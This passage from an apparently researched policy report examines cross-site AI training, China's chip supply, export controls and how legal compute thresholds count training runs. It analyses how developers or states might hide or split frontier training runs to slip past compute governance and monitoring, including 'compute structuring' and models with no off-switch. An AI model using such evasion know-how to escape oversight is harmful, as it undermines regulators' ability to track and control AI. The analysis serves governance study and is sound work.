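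Linking Huawei's two big campuses would narrow the gap only a little. Xataka reports that a sister site at Wuhu, in eastern China, should reach about 151,000 H100-equivalents in December 2027. Horinger is projected to reach 141,000 a few months later, which would bring the total to 292,000. The two sites are roughly 1,200 kilometres apart, not much farther apart than the sites in NVIDIA's test, so a synchronised run across them looks feasible. Together they would have about a quarter of the computing power that Colossus 2 already has, and slightly less than the largest single site had in June 2025.

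A bolder assumption is that one developer could use every chip Huawei sells. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* (2026). Even if all of them matched the 910C, which Xataka puts at 76% of an H100, they would equal about 617,000 H100s, or just over half of Colossus 2. In 100 days at 35% utilisation, they could complete 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A compute penalty of 1.5 would reduce the run's effective compute to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

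That is a very large run, about five times what today's Horinger could do alone in the same time, so pooling could matter a good deal to China. But every buyer of a Huawei chip would have to stop using it for anything else. Chinese companies are short of chips and also need them to serve customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers after it released Kimi K3, to keep enough computing power for existing subscribers.

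Huawei reportedly aimed to make about 750,000 of its new 950PR chips in 2026. Each performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100, so meeting the target would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Even then, two years of Huawei's shipments would provide slightly less computing power than one American site. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said Huawei could not make enough chips even for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

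Those totals leave out chips from other Chinese makers and the NVIDIA chips that Chinese companies bought legally or through smugglers. The legal purchases include H800s bought before the 2023 rule. H20s are much weaker for training, since a million of them would equal only about 150,000 H100s.

The smuggled share is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on planned sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Those were construction plans, so they aren't evidence that the chips arrived. If all 115,000 did, they would add more than Horinger has now. China's total stock may therefore be well above Huawei's share, but it would have to be several times larger to match that of the United States, which has many large sites besides Colossus 2.

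### What holds back supply

Chinese chip production depends on factories and memory, which the controls also target. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made the silicon for the vast majority of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, with memory from Samsung in South Korea. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running its most advanced stable production line at more than 93% of capacity in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

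High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor, is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by then NVIDIA should get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, up from nearly three times. Multiplied together, the 2028 ratios mean NVIDIA would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

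Epoch AI also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's. These are forecasts about secretive companies, and Huawei might do better than expected, but no way of arranging a training run would close a gap that large.

China also has less need to split its runs. American companies consider splitting mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Xataka's account of the Horinger analysis concludes that China is limited by chips rather than electricity, and Tom's Hardware says China can build a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. A company with spare power and few chips would do better to put new chips together on one campus. One report, which Epoch AI treats as unconfirmed, says Horinger will eventually grow to 50 buildings.

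### Which limits splitting weakens

| What the rule limits | Example | Effect of splitting a run |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of each chip | The 2023 limits | Little. Weaker chips still have to make up the difference in number. |
| Speed of each chip's links | The 2022 limit | Some, though mostly through other methods that reduce communication |
| Computing power in one place | The supercomputer definition | Considerable |
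| Number of chips sold | The 50% cap on H200 shipments | None |
| Computing power rented to one company | The November 2026 rule | Little, if regulators can count all the linked sites |

Splitting runs weakens limits on link speed less than it might seem, because DiLoCo and similar methods reduce traffic between replicas, while a chip's fastest links mostly carry traffic within a replica. An H800's slow links would still delay tensor parallelism inside a server, however rarely that server synchronised with servers in another city. The 2022 limit was weak because developers could partly make up for slow links in software, as DeepSeek did, and distributed training is only one way of doing that.

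A limit on cluster size is easier to get around by splitting a run. Two campuses can train a model at nearly the speed of one campus twice the size, so restricting the size of each campus barely restricts the run. The density of chips in a hall is a poor measure of what a company with a fibre network can do, though it was a reasonable measure when a supercomputer had to fit in one building.

Splitting a run can also make scattered chips more useful. China has placed many data centres in its western provinces under a state programme called East Data, West Computing, and a developer might find spare capacity in a dozen of them but not enough in any one. Pooling would help developers use older chips too, including those bought before the rules tightened. The Bureau of Industry and Security was worried about such stocks from the start, and explained in its 2023 rule that delaying the 2022 controls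 by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components for future supercomputers.

Splitting training runs across data centres weakens export controls, but only to a limited extent. It helps China use more of the total computing power of the chips it already has, and each chip it fails to obtain lowers that total.

### Claims of cross-site training in China

Many people have repeated the claim that China is already far ahead in training models across data centres. In September 2024 Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at the consultancy Moor Insights & Strategy, wrote on X that China had been the first to train a single generative AI model across several data centres. He had heard this in conversation, and did not name the developer or model or give the distance between the data centres, the number of chips or the efficiency.

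News sites reported a breakthrough based on Moorhead's post, which still circulates as news. The post is second-hand, and nothing in it can be checked. The claim to be first was also wrong, because Google had already described training Gemini Ultra across data centres in 2023. Moorhead may well have heard about a real run, but the post is not evidence of how well it worked.

China's state telecom operators have given more specific accounts of their own tests. China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained a large model across sites more than 100 kilometres apart at over 95% of the speed of a single site. This measurement is believable, since NVIDIA reported a similar result across ten times the distance, but it comes from a company that sells network services. The trial's speed comparison also doesn't show how many chips the network could support, or whether anyone has used it to train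 a leading model from start to finish.

The biggest claims are about the Future Network Test Facility, a national research network that began operating in December 2025. Chinese press reports said it joins computing centres across 2,000 kilometres into one pool with 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Liu Yunjie, who leads the project, said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 500,000 steps, and that each step would take 16 seconds on the new network but more than 20 seconds longer without it.

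His arithmetic is correct. At 16 seconds a step the run would take 93 days, and the extra 20 seconds a step would add 116 days. Distance adds little delay, since two trips over 2,000 kilometres of fibre take only 20 milliseconds. The 98% figure is plausible with enough reserved capacity and few lost packets.

The example still illustrates what the network could do rather than describing a completed run. The reports did not give the number or type of chips behind the 98%, or identify the single data centre used for comparison. A fast research network would be useful for linking Chinese data centres, and the claim deserves to be taken seriously as a claim about networking, but it is weak evidence that China has got around its chip shortage by pooling computing power.

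### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have reportedly preferred the simpler option of renting NVIDIA chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this became common. The 2023 rule prohibited exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, even when the chips went to a third country. It did not expressly address foreign data centres that kept the chips and sold Chinese companies time on them. Many companies concluded that buying the chips was illegal but renting them was not, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the ranking of chip importers.

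In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the diffusion rule, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. He was estimating in conversation, and the capacity figure covers data centres of every kind. But at Epoch AI's 1,700 watts per H100, a tenth of that capacity could power about 176,000 H100s, which would have more than twice Horinger's computing power.

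A Chinese customer that rents chips abroad gets recent hardware in one building, with fast links and software its engineers know, and avoids the extra compute that a split run needs. About 32,000 GB200 GPUs would match the computing power of the roughly 113,000 Huawei chips at Horinger. Renting also adds computing power from outside China's own stock, which splitting a run among domestic sites cannot do.

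The November 2026 rule targets this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to chips with a total performance score above 12 million. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

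A total score of 12 million is equivalent to 758 H100s, which agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is also equivalent to about 300 GB200 GPUs, or four racks. At 35% utilisation, this much computing power could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, roughly two-thirds of what DeepSeek-V3 took and 1/44 of the 10²⁶ FLOP example.

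According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold applies across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that jointly train one model share a workload and keep copies of the same parameters, so they appear to fit that description. If they do, splitting a run among them would not be an easy way around the threshold. The law firm advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule combines sites.

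The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if its data-centre customer refuses to identify its users. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner later starts serving such a company. These provisions depend on operators finding out who their customers are and who owns them, which is harder when a customer uses several unrelated providers.

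The bureau says this kind of rental was already illegal under the 2023 rule, but Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau will judge each application individually, and its decisions will largely determine how much rented computing power Chinese developers lose.

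## What legal compute thresholds count

AI safety laws use computing power to decide which developers have extra duties, rather than who may buy chips. Most of them use a compute threshold, which applies to a model once its training compute exceeds a set total, wherever the chips are. A cluster threshold applies to a group of chips that could together reach a set speed, measured in FLOP/s, even if nobody is training a large model on them.

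Splitting a run affects the two in different ways:

training compute = the sum over all sites of (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time)

computing power of one site = chips at that site × peak speed

Dividing the same chips evenly among ten sites gives each site a tenth of the total computing power. The compute used for training stays the same, or rises if the split run needs extra compute.

### The laws and their figures

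| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations for a model, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |

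The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission counts training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers must estimate the total before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed the threshold.

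California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year in revenue.

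The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines these models in the same words as California's law. The original version covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million, but lawmakers dropped that test when they adopted California's definitions, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports, and it adds a yearly independent audit for large developers.

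Models of the size discussed so far can fall between the EU's threshold and the states' threshold, which is ten times higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### Counting the operations

The Commission lets developers count from the hardware or from the model. The hardware formula is

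C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, H is their peak speed and U is their utilisation. Developers who mix chip types use an average for H, weighted by the number of each type. Nothing in the formula depends on where the chips are.

Using average chip speed and average utilisation can give a slightly wrong total when different chips have different utilisation. Suppose a run uses 10,000 H100s at 40% and 10,000 A100s at 50%. Calculating each group separately and adding the results gives 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Multiplying the total number of chips by their average peak speed and a simple average utilisation of 45% gives 5.9 × 10¹⁸, which is 6% too high. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so this error would rarely matter.

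That margin is wide enough to make it unclear whether some models cross a threshold. Meituan's published figures imply that LongCat-2.0 took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so reasonable estimates could put it above or below the EU's threshold.

Operations count equally under the guidelines, whatever their number format. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may finish sooner, but the total stays the same. The Commission excludes the extra operations needed to recompute intermediate results, which is often necessary on chips with little memory. A run on such chips therefore doesn't count as larger than the same run on chips with more memory.

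Estimates of training compute based on the model usually use the 6ND rule, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but only for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the count should be based on the operations the chips perform, which depend on the active parameters. Using all of LongCat-2.0's 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table.

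### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 had both kinds of threshold. Harned's 2024 law-firm article, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes the cluster threshold as covering a single data centre with 100-gigabit networking and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The order required those with such clusters to report to the federal government.

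About 101,000 H100s would reach the limit at their 16-bit speed, or 51,000 at their 8-bit speed. A company with 120,000 H100s in one data centre would have exceeded it on either measure. If the company had put 30,000 in each of four data centres, none of the four would have exceeded the limit, although good fibre could let them train one model together at nearly full speed.

The test also missed some large training runs on a single cluster. For example, a cluster of 50,000 H100s was below the limit even when measured by its peak 8-bit speed, but at 35% of its peak 16-bit speed it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 67 days.

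Harned says the order's 10²⁶ test for models applied only when the training took place in a data centre of this kind. If so, splitting a run could also have exempted a model from the compute threshold. But the only part of the order he cites is about malicious cyber activity, so the condition may not have applied to the separate duty to report on large models.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration later set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. Crowell & Moring report that the scheme lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute figure.

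The cluster test did not have to be limited to one data centre. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same speeds without requiring a single data centre, according to Harned. The US export rule of November 2026 also adds up computing power across linked data centres. Lawmakers who write such rules have to decide which sites to count together, which is easy for two campuses with a private fibre link and harder for rented servers that exchange data every 20 minutes.

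Hyperdimensional's 2024 newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that training across data centres challenges compute thresholds in general. Its main example is a proposed rule requiring data centres to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. Splitting a training run weakens such a rule because each data centre measures only its own share of the compute. The total used to train the model stays the same, though a regulator may find it harder to establish.

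### One company and twenty sites

Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, divided equally among 20 sites. Each site performs 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the states' threshold. The company still exceeds the thresholds in California, New York and the EU, because all three laws count all the computation that went into the model. Spreading the sites across several countries would not change the total. The EU act applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer a model on the EU market.

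How the threshold applies is less clear when two unrelated companies share the work. If each contributes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which puts the model over the states' threshold. But California defines a frontier developer as a "person" who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above that threshold to train the model, and under a literal reading neither company meets that definition.

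SB 53's definitions do not specify whether the two companies together could count as one person, and a court might decide that they do. New York's definition of a person explicitly includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert".

In the EU, the duties fall on whoever puts the model on the market under their own name. This includes a company that pays another to develop its model, even if it owns no chips.

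### A split run that needs more compute

If training with infrequent synchronisation takes 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same performance, a distributed run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model about as good as a single-site run of 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the scaling relation used earlier for DiLoCo, its loss would be about 2% higher than that of a single-site run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

None of the definitions adjusts for inefficiency. The split run reaches the threshold with a less capable model than an ordinary run would, so a compute threshold is stricter on distributed training. In the EU, the developer could use benchmark scores to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but would have to convince the Commission. The definitions in California and New York have no such exception.

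It is less certain whether work lost to failures counts. When a run goes back to a checkpoint, the discarded steps do not affect the finished model. The Commission excludes failed experiments and counts discarded synthetic data, but it does not mention discarded training steps. During the Gemini 2.5 run, replays and rollbacks made up about 4.5% of the computed steps, so counting them would matter only for models very close to the threshold.

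### Replicas trained apart and merged

When a developer creates a model by merging or averaging the weights (parameters) of several others, the European Commission explicitly counts the compute used to train all of those weights. Four models trained separately with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would be below the EU's threshold, but merging them would produce a model with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

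Two questions remain. The first is how to count training that merged models have in common. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes four copies, trains each with another 10²⁴ FLOP and merges them. Counting the base once gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting it in every copy gives 2.4 × 10²⁵. Counting it once seems better, since the chips did that work only once, but the guidelines do not cover this case.

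Someone who modifies an existing model normally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Merging models uses almost none, so a hobbyist who merged two models published by others, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, might not count as the provider of the result, even though it would be above the threshold. The guidelines do not explain how the two rules fit together.

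The laws in California and New York do not mention merging. A DiLoCo run should still count as a whole, because its replicas keep returning to one shared set of parameters, which makes it a single training run in any ordinary sense. It is less clear how the laws treat models that developers train separately from start to finish and average once at the end, because the definitions refer to "the original training run" and these models have several.

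### Data and reinforcement learning from elsewhere

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate such data unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes compute spent on rejected material, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total.

This rule matters a lot for reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that wrote attempts did about four times as much computation as the servers that updated the model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain a model and another 5 × 10²³ for updates during reinforcement learning. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, writing the attempts would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the attempts and 8.5 × 10²⁴ without them, so the model would exceed the EU's threshold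 only if the attempts were counted.

The guidelines do not mention these attempts by name, but the attempts are a kind of generated data, and the Commission's general rule covers "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The location of the machines does not matter, nor does whether a contractor runs them, because work done on the provider's behalf counts towards the same model. Compute used to train a separate model to score the attempts does not count.

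In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. The small model's total includes the compute the larger model uses to write private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then writes a trillion tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, the writing takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If training the smaller model takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its total is 6 × 10²⁴. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, even though the larger model's training compute was ten times the threshold.

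New York's original law also covered models distilled from frontier models if they cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition leaves them out.

Both state laws mention reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. The compute used for reinforcement learning would naturally include generating the model's attempts. A court could treat generating synthetic data as part of training or as preparation for it, and that choice might determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

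The states also count later modifications only if "the developer" makes them. If one company pretrains a model and an unrelated company adds reinforcement learning, the combined total may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without either company having used that much. The EU's one-third rule is clearer here. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a second company would become a provider once it used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it.

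### A community run with no single developer

When many people contribute chips, the total compute is still the sum of their contributions, but somebody has to be responsible for it. The European Commission expects the provider to be "usually the coordinator" of the collaboration, or possibly the collaboration itself, depending on the case. This would settle who is responsible in most existing projects. For example, Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI led the training of Covenant-72B.

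It would not settle the case of a fully decentralised run with no organiser. New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert" might cover the contributors, but people who have never communicated could dispute that they were acting together. New York's law also applies to a model developed "in whole or in part" in the state, so one contributor's server there might bring the model within its scope. Universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research.

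Even if a regulator identified the developer, the project would probably have far less than $500 million in revenue, so it would be exempt from the heaviest state duties. It would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. The fines listed in the RAISE Act apply only to large developers.

The EU act has no revenue test, and open-source models above its threshold do not get the exemptions that other open-source models do. But the act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Uploading a model to a public repository normally counts as placing it on the market, but a project run entirely by volunteers might argue that its activity is not commercial.

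These questions have mattered little in practice so far. Even Covenant-72B would need about 20 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold and about 200 times as much to reach the states'.

### Why compute is only a proxy

Lawmakers want to regulate models that can do dangerous things, but they cannot measure a model's abilities before it exists. They can ask how much compute a developer intends to use, since developers have to plan the amount in advance anyway. More compute allows a larger model and more training data, both of which generally lower the loss. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities but still considers it the most suitable one at present.

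The same amount of compute can produce very different models. A system that can only transcribe speech may take 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The guidelines list a language model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP on 3.3 trillion tokens. The smaller model used 1.7 times as much compute but may well be less capable.

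Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and ability over time. If they halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth as much. That would be far below the states' threshold, and the developer could keep all the chips in one building.

Hyperdimensional pointed out in 2024 that models with 8 billion parameters had matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks within 18 months. A dense model of that size would need about 200 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The comparison probably overstates the progress, since small models can do well on popular benchmarks without matching a large model's knowledge, but small models are clearly becoming more capable.

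Post-training has a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, were trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering, and they did better when given more time. According to Hyperdimensional, SB 1047 would probably not have covered the first two, although the bill was meant for the next generation of frontier models. Today's state laws do count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but none of these thresholds counts the compute a finished model uses to answer a question. Giving a model more time to answer can therefore make it more useful without changing its legal total.

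Developers can also combine finished models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers linked six openly available models so that each could use the others' answers. Together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark. One such benchmark is weak evidence of overall ability, but the result still raises a legal question, because each model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and so none would exceed the threshold on its own.

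A fixed threshold also covers more models as chips get cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models may be ordinary by then, while some of the more dangerous ones could fall below the threshold. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models "behind the frontier" might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

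The EU is better placed to deal with such models, because its compute threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and it can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California's law defines the models it covers by compute alone. The state's Department of Technology must review that definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

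## Whether distributed training defeats compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI through rules about chips and training compute. A training run split among 20 sites counts in full towards a legal threshold, but only if somebody reports it or a regulator finds it. Critics argue that distributed training makes such rules unenforceable because developers will no longer need large, conspicuous data centres.

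The argument has five premises:

1. Governments enforce their rules by seeing large concentrations of chips.
2. A developer can split a frontier-scale run among sites too small to attract attention.
3. The developer can gather enough chips for those sites unnoticed.
4. The extra cost is bearable.
5. Nothing else reveals the run.

If all five are true, a determined developer can cross any compute threshold in secret. How many are true depends heavily on who the developer is.

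### What governments can see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw hundreds of megawatts and show up in satellite images, like those Epoch AI used at Horinger. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. His plan depends on finding and monitoring those data centres.

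*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A dishonest company could therefore misstate its total without splitting its training run across sites. Splitting the run would help only once regulators had begun to look for large sites, so the premise that they do describes possible future rules better than current ones.

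Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thought compute thresholds were good enough for the Biden administration's immediate purpose of getting a few leading companies to talk to the government about their plans. He did not worry much that those companies would hide their training runs, but did worry that someone else might. He expected thresholds to be ineffective for longer-term policy or for rules that impose real costs on developers.

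### Small sites and large runs

The second premise has become more plausible since Ball wrote in 2024. He pointed out that nobody knew whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of hardware. Covenant-72B has since been trained on servers from many owners, and Google has combined two generations of its chips in one run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of MIRI, finds in a simulation that developers could reach existing thresholds using only small sites. The estimated costs rise steeply with scale and are based on extrapolation.

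Real training runs give only limited evidence that distributed training defeats compute governance, because the large runs used large sites and the runs on small sites were small. Google and Meta split their runs between buildings full of chips. Even in Epoch AI's design for 23 sites, each site would draw at least 300 megawatts, which would make it easy to notice. Covenant-72B used small sites, but only about 1/200 of the compute at which the American state laws apply. Nobody has measured how much extra compute a frontier model would need if it were trained with thousands of replicas.

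Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, doubted that ordinary computers could be used for frontier training at all, saying in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the internet was too slow and unreliable. Ball also thought it unlikely that millions of people would train a frontier model on their own devices.

Reinforcement learning could change this, because it is easier to split across data centres than pretraining. Transformer warns that if it becomes more important, developers may have less need for the big facilities and fibre networks that make them easy to monitor. Erdil cautioned that researchers did not yet understand reinforcement learning well. A developer would still need a strong pretrained model to start from.

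### Gathering the chips and paying for them

A training run split across data centres still needs at least as many chips as one in a single location. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example needed about 33,400 H100s, and a compute penalty of 1.5 would raise that to about 50,000.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two compute governance researchers, told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated. According to the article, only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. A government could track the chips those companies buy, wherever they install them. The article adds that the work of laying fibre between sites would be easy to notice. New fibre is a less reliable sign than chip purchases, since a training run that synchronises rarely may not need it.

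Barnett gives the best reason to doubt that governments can keep track of computing power. Even if most of it stays in large data centres, the rest may keep growing until it is enough for a dangerous training run. Smuggled chips often leave no formal records, and the number of AI chips in smaller countries is rising quickly. He considers this spread very hard to reverse.

A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" when the aim is to avoid oversight. The name comes from finance, where criminals split a large payment into parts too small for a bank to report.

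*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, says that a cloud provider can fairly easily detect a training run spread across its own data centres, but that several providers would struggle to combine their data to detect a run split among them. However, a developer would have trouble finding more than ten providers with enough capacity, and more trouble using them all without anyone noticing.

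The fourth premise, that the developer can bear the cost, depends on what it would gain. In the example, a compute penalty of 1.5 means using about 16,700 more H100s for 100 days. At the earlier price of $25,000 each, spread over four years of use, they would cost about $29 million, plus about $5 million for electricity. A run with many small sites would probably cost far more. California's law imposes light duties by comparison, and its penalties are up to $1 million per violation. A company that can afford a frontier run would be foolish to spend tens of millions of dollars avoiding those duties, especially as it would still risk the penalty.

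If a rule banned such training altogether, a developer that expected a large commercial or military advantage might become willing to accept a very high compute penalty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calls the added costs "economically unpalatable" at present but warns that tighter regulation could make developers willing to pay them.

### What else would reveal a run

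Instruments alone cannot dependably find a hidden training run. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network activity. Those tests involved cooperative cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer trying to mislead it. Accuracy also falls when several providers share the work. Electricity meters can reveal a large group of chips, but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. There is no published estimate of how often the meters would raise false alarms.

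The people and money involved are more likely to reveal a training run. Someone has to sell the chips, pay for them, install them and repair them. Many sites need more staff than one site does, and any of those people could disclose the run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* says purchases on the necessary scale are easy to detect when a private organisation makes them in a market economy. It recommends that investigators examine the accounts of suspected developers, much as they do in money-laundering cases.

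The fifth premise is weak for any developer that wants customers. If a company sells a model that performs like those of the leading developers, regulators can also ask how it was trained and demand the records. This would be too late for a rule meant to prevent the training, but enough for most of the duties in today's laws.

### A company, a state and a volunteer network

For a company under public law, the argument fails mainly because the third, fourth and fifth premises don't hold. Its suppliers, staff, lenders and customers all know something about its computing, and it gains little from hiding a training run while the duties are light. A small company with few customers and a strong motive would be harder to catch, but it would also have more trouble paying for the chips.

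The argument is much stronger for a state, which might want to hide a training run from other governments after agreeing to limit AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI proposed such an agreement in 2025, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, restrict some AI research, and require owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust one another.

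A state could accept almost any compute penalty, refuse to let inspectors into military sites and punish employees who spoke out. It would still have to obtain the chips while foreign intelligence services watched for them. It might not need to split the training run across sites, because Barnett's two worries, secret military data centres and governments stockpiling chips before an agreement takes effect, could each defeat verification even if all the chips were in one building. No such agreement is in force, so the strongest version of the argument concerns a rule that governments have not yet adopted.

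A volunteer network can hardly keep its training run secret, because it has to advertise to attract members, but authorities may have nobody they can order to stop it. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which members' machines coordinate directly with one another and keep running when some of them leave, so shutting down one server would achieve little.

Distributed networks could also make models harder to control after training. At present, anyone who wants to run a large published model at scale needs specialised chips, usually in a data centre, where authorities can intervene. If the network that trained a model also ran it on its members' machines, authorities would lose that point of intervention. Kryś and colleagues say that people working on decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

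Existing volunteer projects have organisers and are far below the legal thresholds. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging each system by the risk it adds to what is already available, and take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to build defences, governments may not need to intervene.

### No documented case so far

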